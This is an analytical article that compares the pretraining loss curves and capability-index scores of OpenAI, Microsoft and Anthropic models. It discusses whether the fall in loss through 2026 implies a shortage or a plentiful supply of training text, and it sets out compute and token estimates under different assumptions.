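Systematic shifts are harder to rule out. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several choices that can change a model's pretraining loss without making the finished model worse. They include how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, whether the model trains on additional objectives, and whether the test text has the same format as the training text. Kaplan's concern was that companies could make their loss look worse to stay under a limit. The same choices could also make two measurements made in good faith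 differ for reasons unrelated to data. Still, a second company got a similar result with its own model, which makes it less likely that the result is purely an artefact.

### Microsoft's and Anthropic's figures

With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code and measured a loss of 0.819. Thezvi quotes Suleyman describing this as close to GPT-5.6 Sol's loss. MAI-2 Base is therefore well ahead of GPT-4.5, the largest known attempt to improve on GPT-4 by pretraining alone.

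Anthropic measured its models on different text and in different units, so only the shape of its curve is comparable with OpenAI's, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. The values come from 机器之心:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
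| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
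| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Over the next seven months, counting unreleased models, it fell by 0.025, about twice the earlier rate. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, one reason METR gives is that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account, since a company with a smaller backlog should show a smaller jump.

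Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is at most five times GPT-4's compute. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining took even less.

If all 10²⁶ FLOP went into pretraining, the usual formula gives these runs 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per active parameter, 32 trillion at 60 and 58 trillion at 200. Alibaba had already assembled 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, so unless Anthropic heavily overtrained its models, it could have built them with no more text than another company had a year earlier. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone could find the 82 trillion tokens needed for a full step.

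Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because companies need a great deal of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. His mention of synthetic data suggests that Anthropic generates a considerable amount of training text, though he does not say how much of it goes into pretraining. "Better algorithms" may also include better selection of text, which accounted for most of the measured gains in Patel and Han's small experiments.

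The strongest Claude models may be exceptions to the 10²⁶ figure. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that "most" leaves room for Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 to have used more. He considers about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP possible for Fable 5 and guesses that methods introduced in 2026 are worth about three times as much compute. He also infers from the shape of the curves that both companies keep pretraining their existing models on more tokens. If so, Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5 with more training, and its improvement from 0.250 to 0.237 would have required extra text, whether new, repeated or synthetic. These are an outsider's guesses, and much can depend on facts that Anthropic has not released.

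### Why greater ability doesn't prove there was more text

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, although GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and o3's is only 0.002 lower. The three Claude Sonnet models in the table all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. These gains came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

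(Comparisons between the companies are less fair. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the version the public can use.)

Capability grew faster when OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat than when it fell. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in eleven months while loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points in nineteen months while loss fell by 0.141. Points may be harder to gain near the top of the scale, but these scores show no sign of a jump to match the fall in loss.

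Other measures show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when the best score began to rise almost twice as fast, and notes that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. On Epoch AI's public version of the index, which uses a different scale, o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 in December. By then, OpenAI's pretraining loss was no better than it had been two years earlier.

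Researchers at METR proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark results depend partly on how well it predicts text and partly on how well it uses additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length or check its work. These two abilities can improve at different times. If the researchers are right, OpenAI would have gained mainly on the second from 2024 to 2025 and more on the first in 2026, so the overall score could keep rising without a break. METR calls this a hypothesis and says such notes get less review than its full reports.

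*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page opened in 2024, separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later than OpenAI did. Anthropic sped up before most of the 2026 fall in its loss, whereas OpenAI sped up while its loss was flat.

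The rapid improvement of AI in 2024 and 2025 is not evidence that pretraining text was plentiful, because a company could have run out of new text in those years and still released much better models.

### How much text would the fall have needed?

One can ask how much more text OpenAI would have used if it had reached GPT-6.2 Astra's loss by scaling alone, with GPT-4's methods and equally good text. The answer depends on the test set's unknown floor. The table applies the re-fitted Chinchilla formula to the fall from 0.91 to 0.761 for two possible floors:

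| Assumed floor | Share of removable loss that was removed | Compute needed | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | about 5 times GPT-4's | about 2 times GPT-4's |
| 0.7 | 71% | about 1,000 times GPT-4's | about 30 times GPT-4's |

OpenAI could easily have found enough text if the lower floor is right. If the higher one is right, it would have needed about 250 trillion tokens, most of Epoch AI's central estimate of all public text, even if GPT-4 used only 8.2 trillion. Nobody thinks OpenAI used a thousand times GPT-4's compute for this model, so under the higher floor, better methods or better text must account for most of the improvement. The formula is also uncertain for code. The published losses are therefore compatible with almost any view about the supply of text.

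The loss figures do count against the strongest pessimistic predictions. In 2023 Patel's Skeptic expected high-quality text to run out within about a year, and in late 2024 many people took Orion's troubles as a sign that pretraining had stopped improving models. By November 2026 OpenAI's best loss was 0.14 below that of GPT-4.5, and Microsoft and Anthropic had also made progress. If GPT-4.5 did run into a shortage of good code, OpenAI found a way around it within about a year.

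The loss figures are consistent with Epoch AI's more careful forecast, which has a median date of 2028 and never implied that loss would stop falling in 2026. The last of the claims that divide optimists from pessimists, that loss in the largest runs keeps up with earlier scaling laws, also remains open. Scaling laws relate loss to compute and text, but both companies plotted it against time.

Anthropic's next large model may be a better test of a data limit. The company announced on 30 November that it would delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that the run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or three quarters of a full step beyond GPT-4. It would need 71 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per active parameter, or about 120 trillion at 60, the ratio he now assumes for Anthropic's models.
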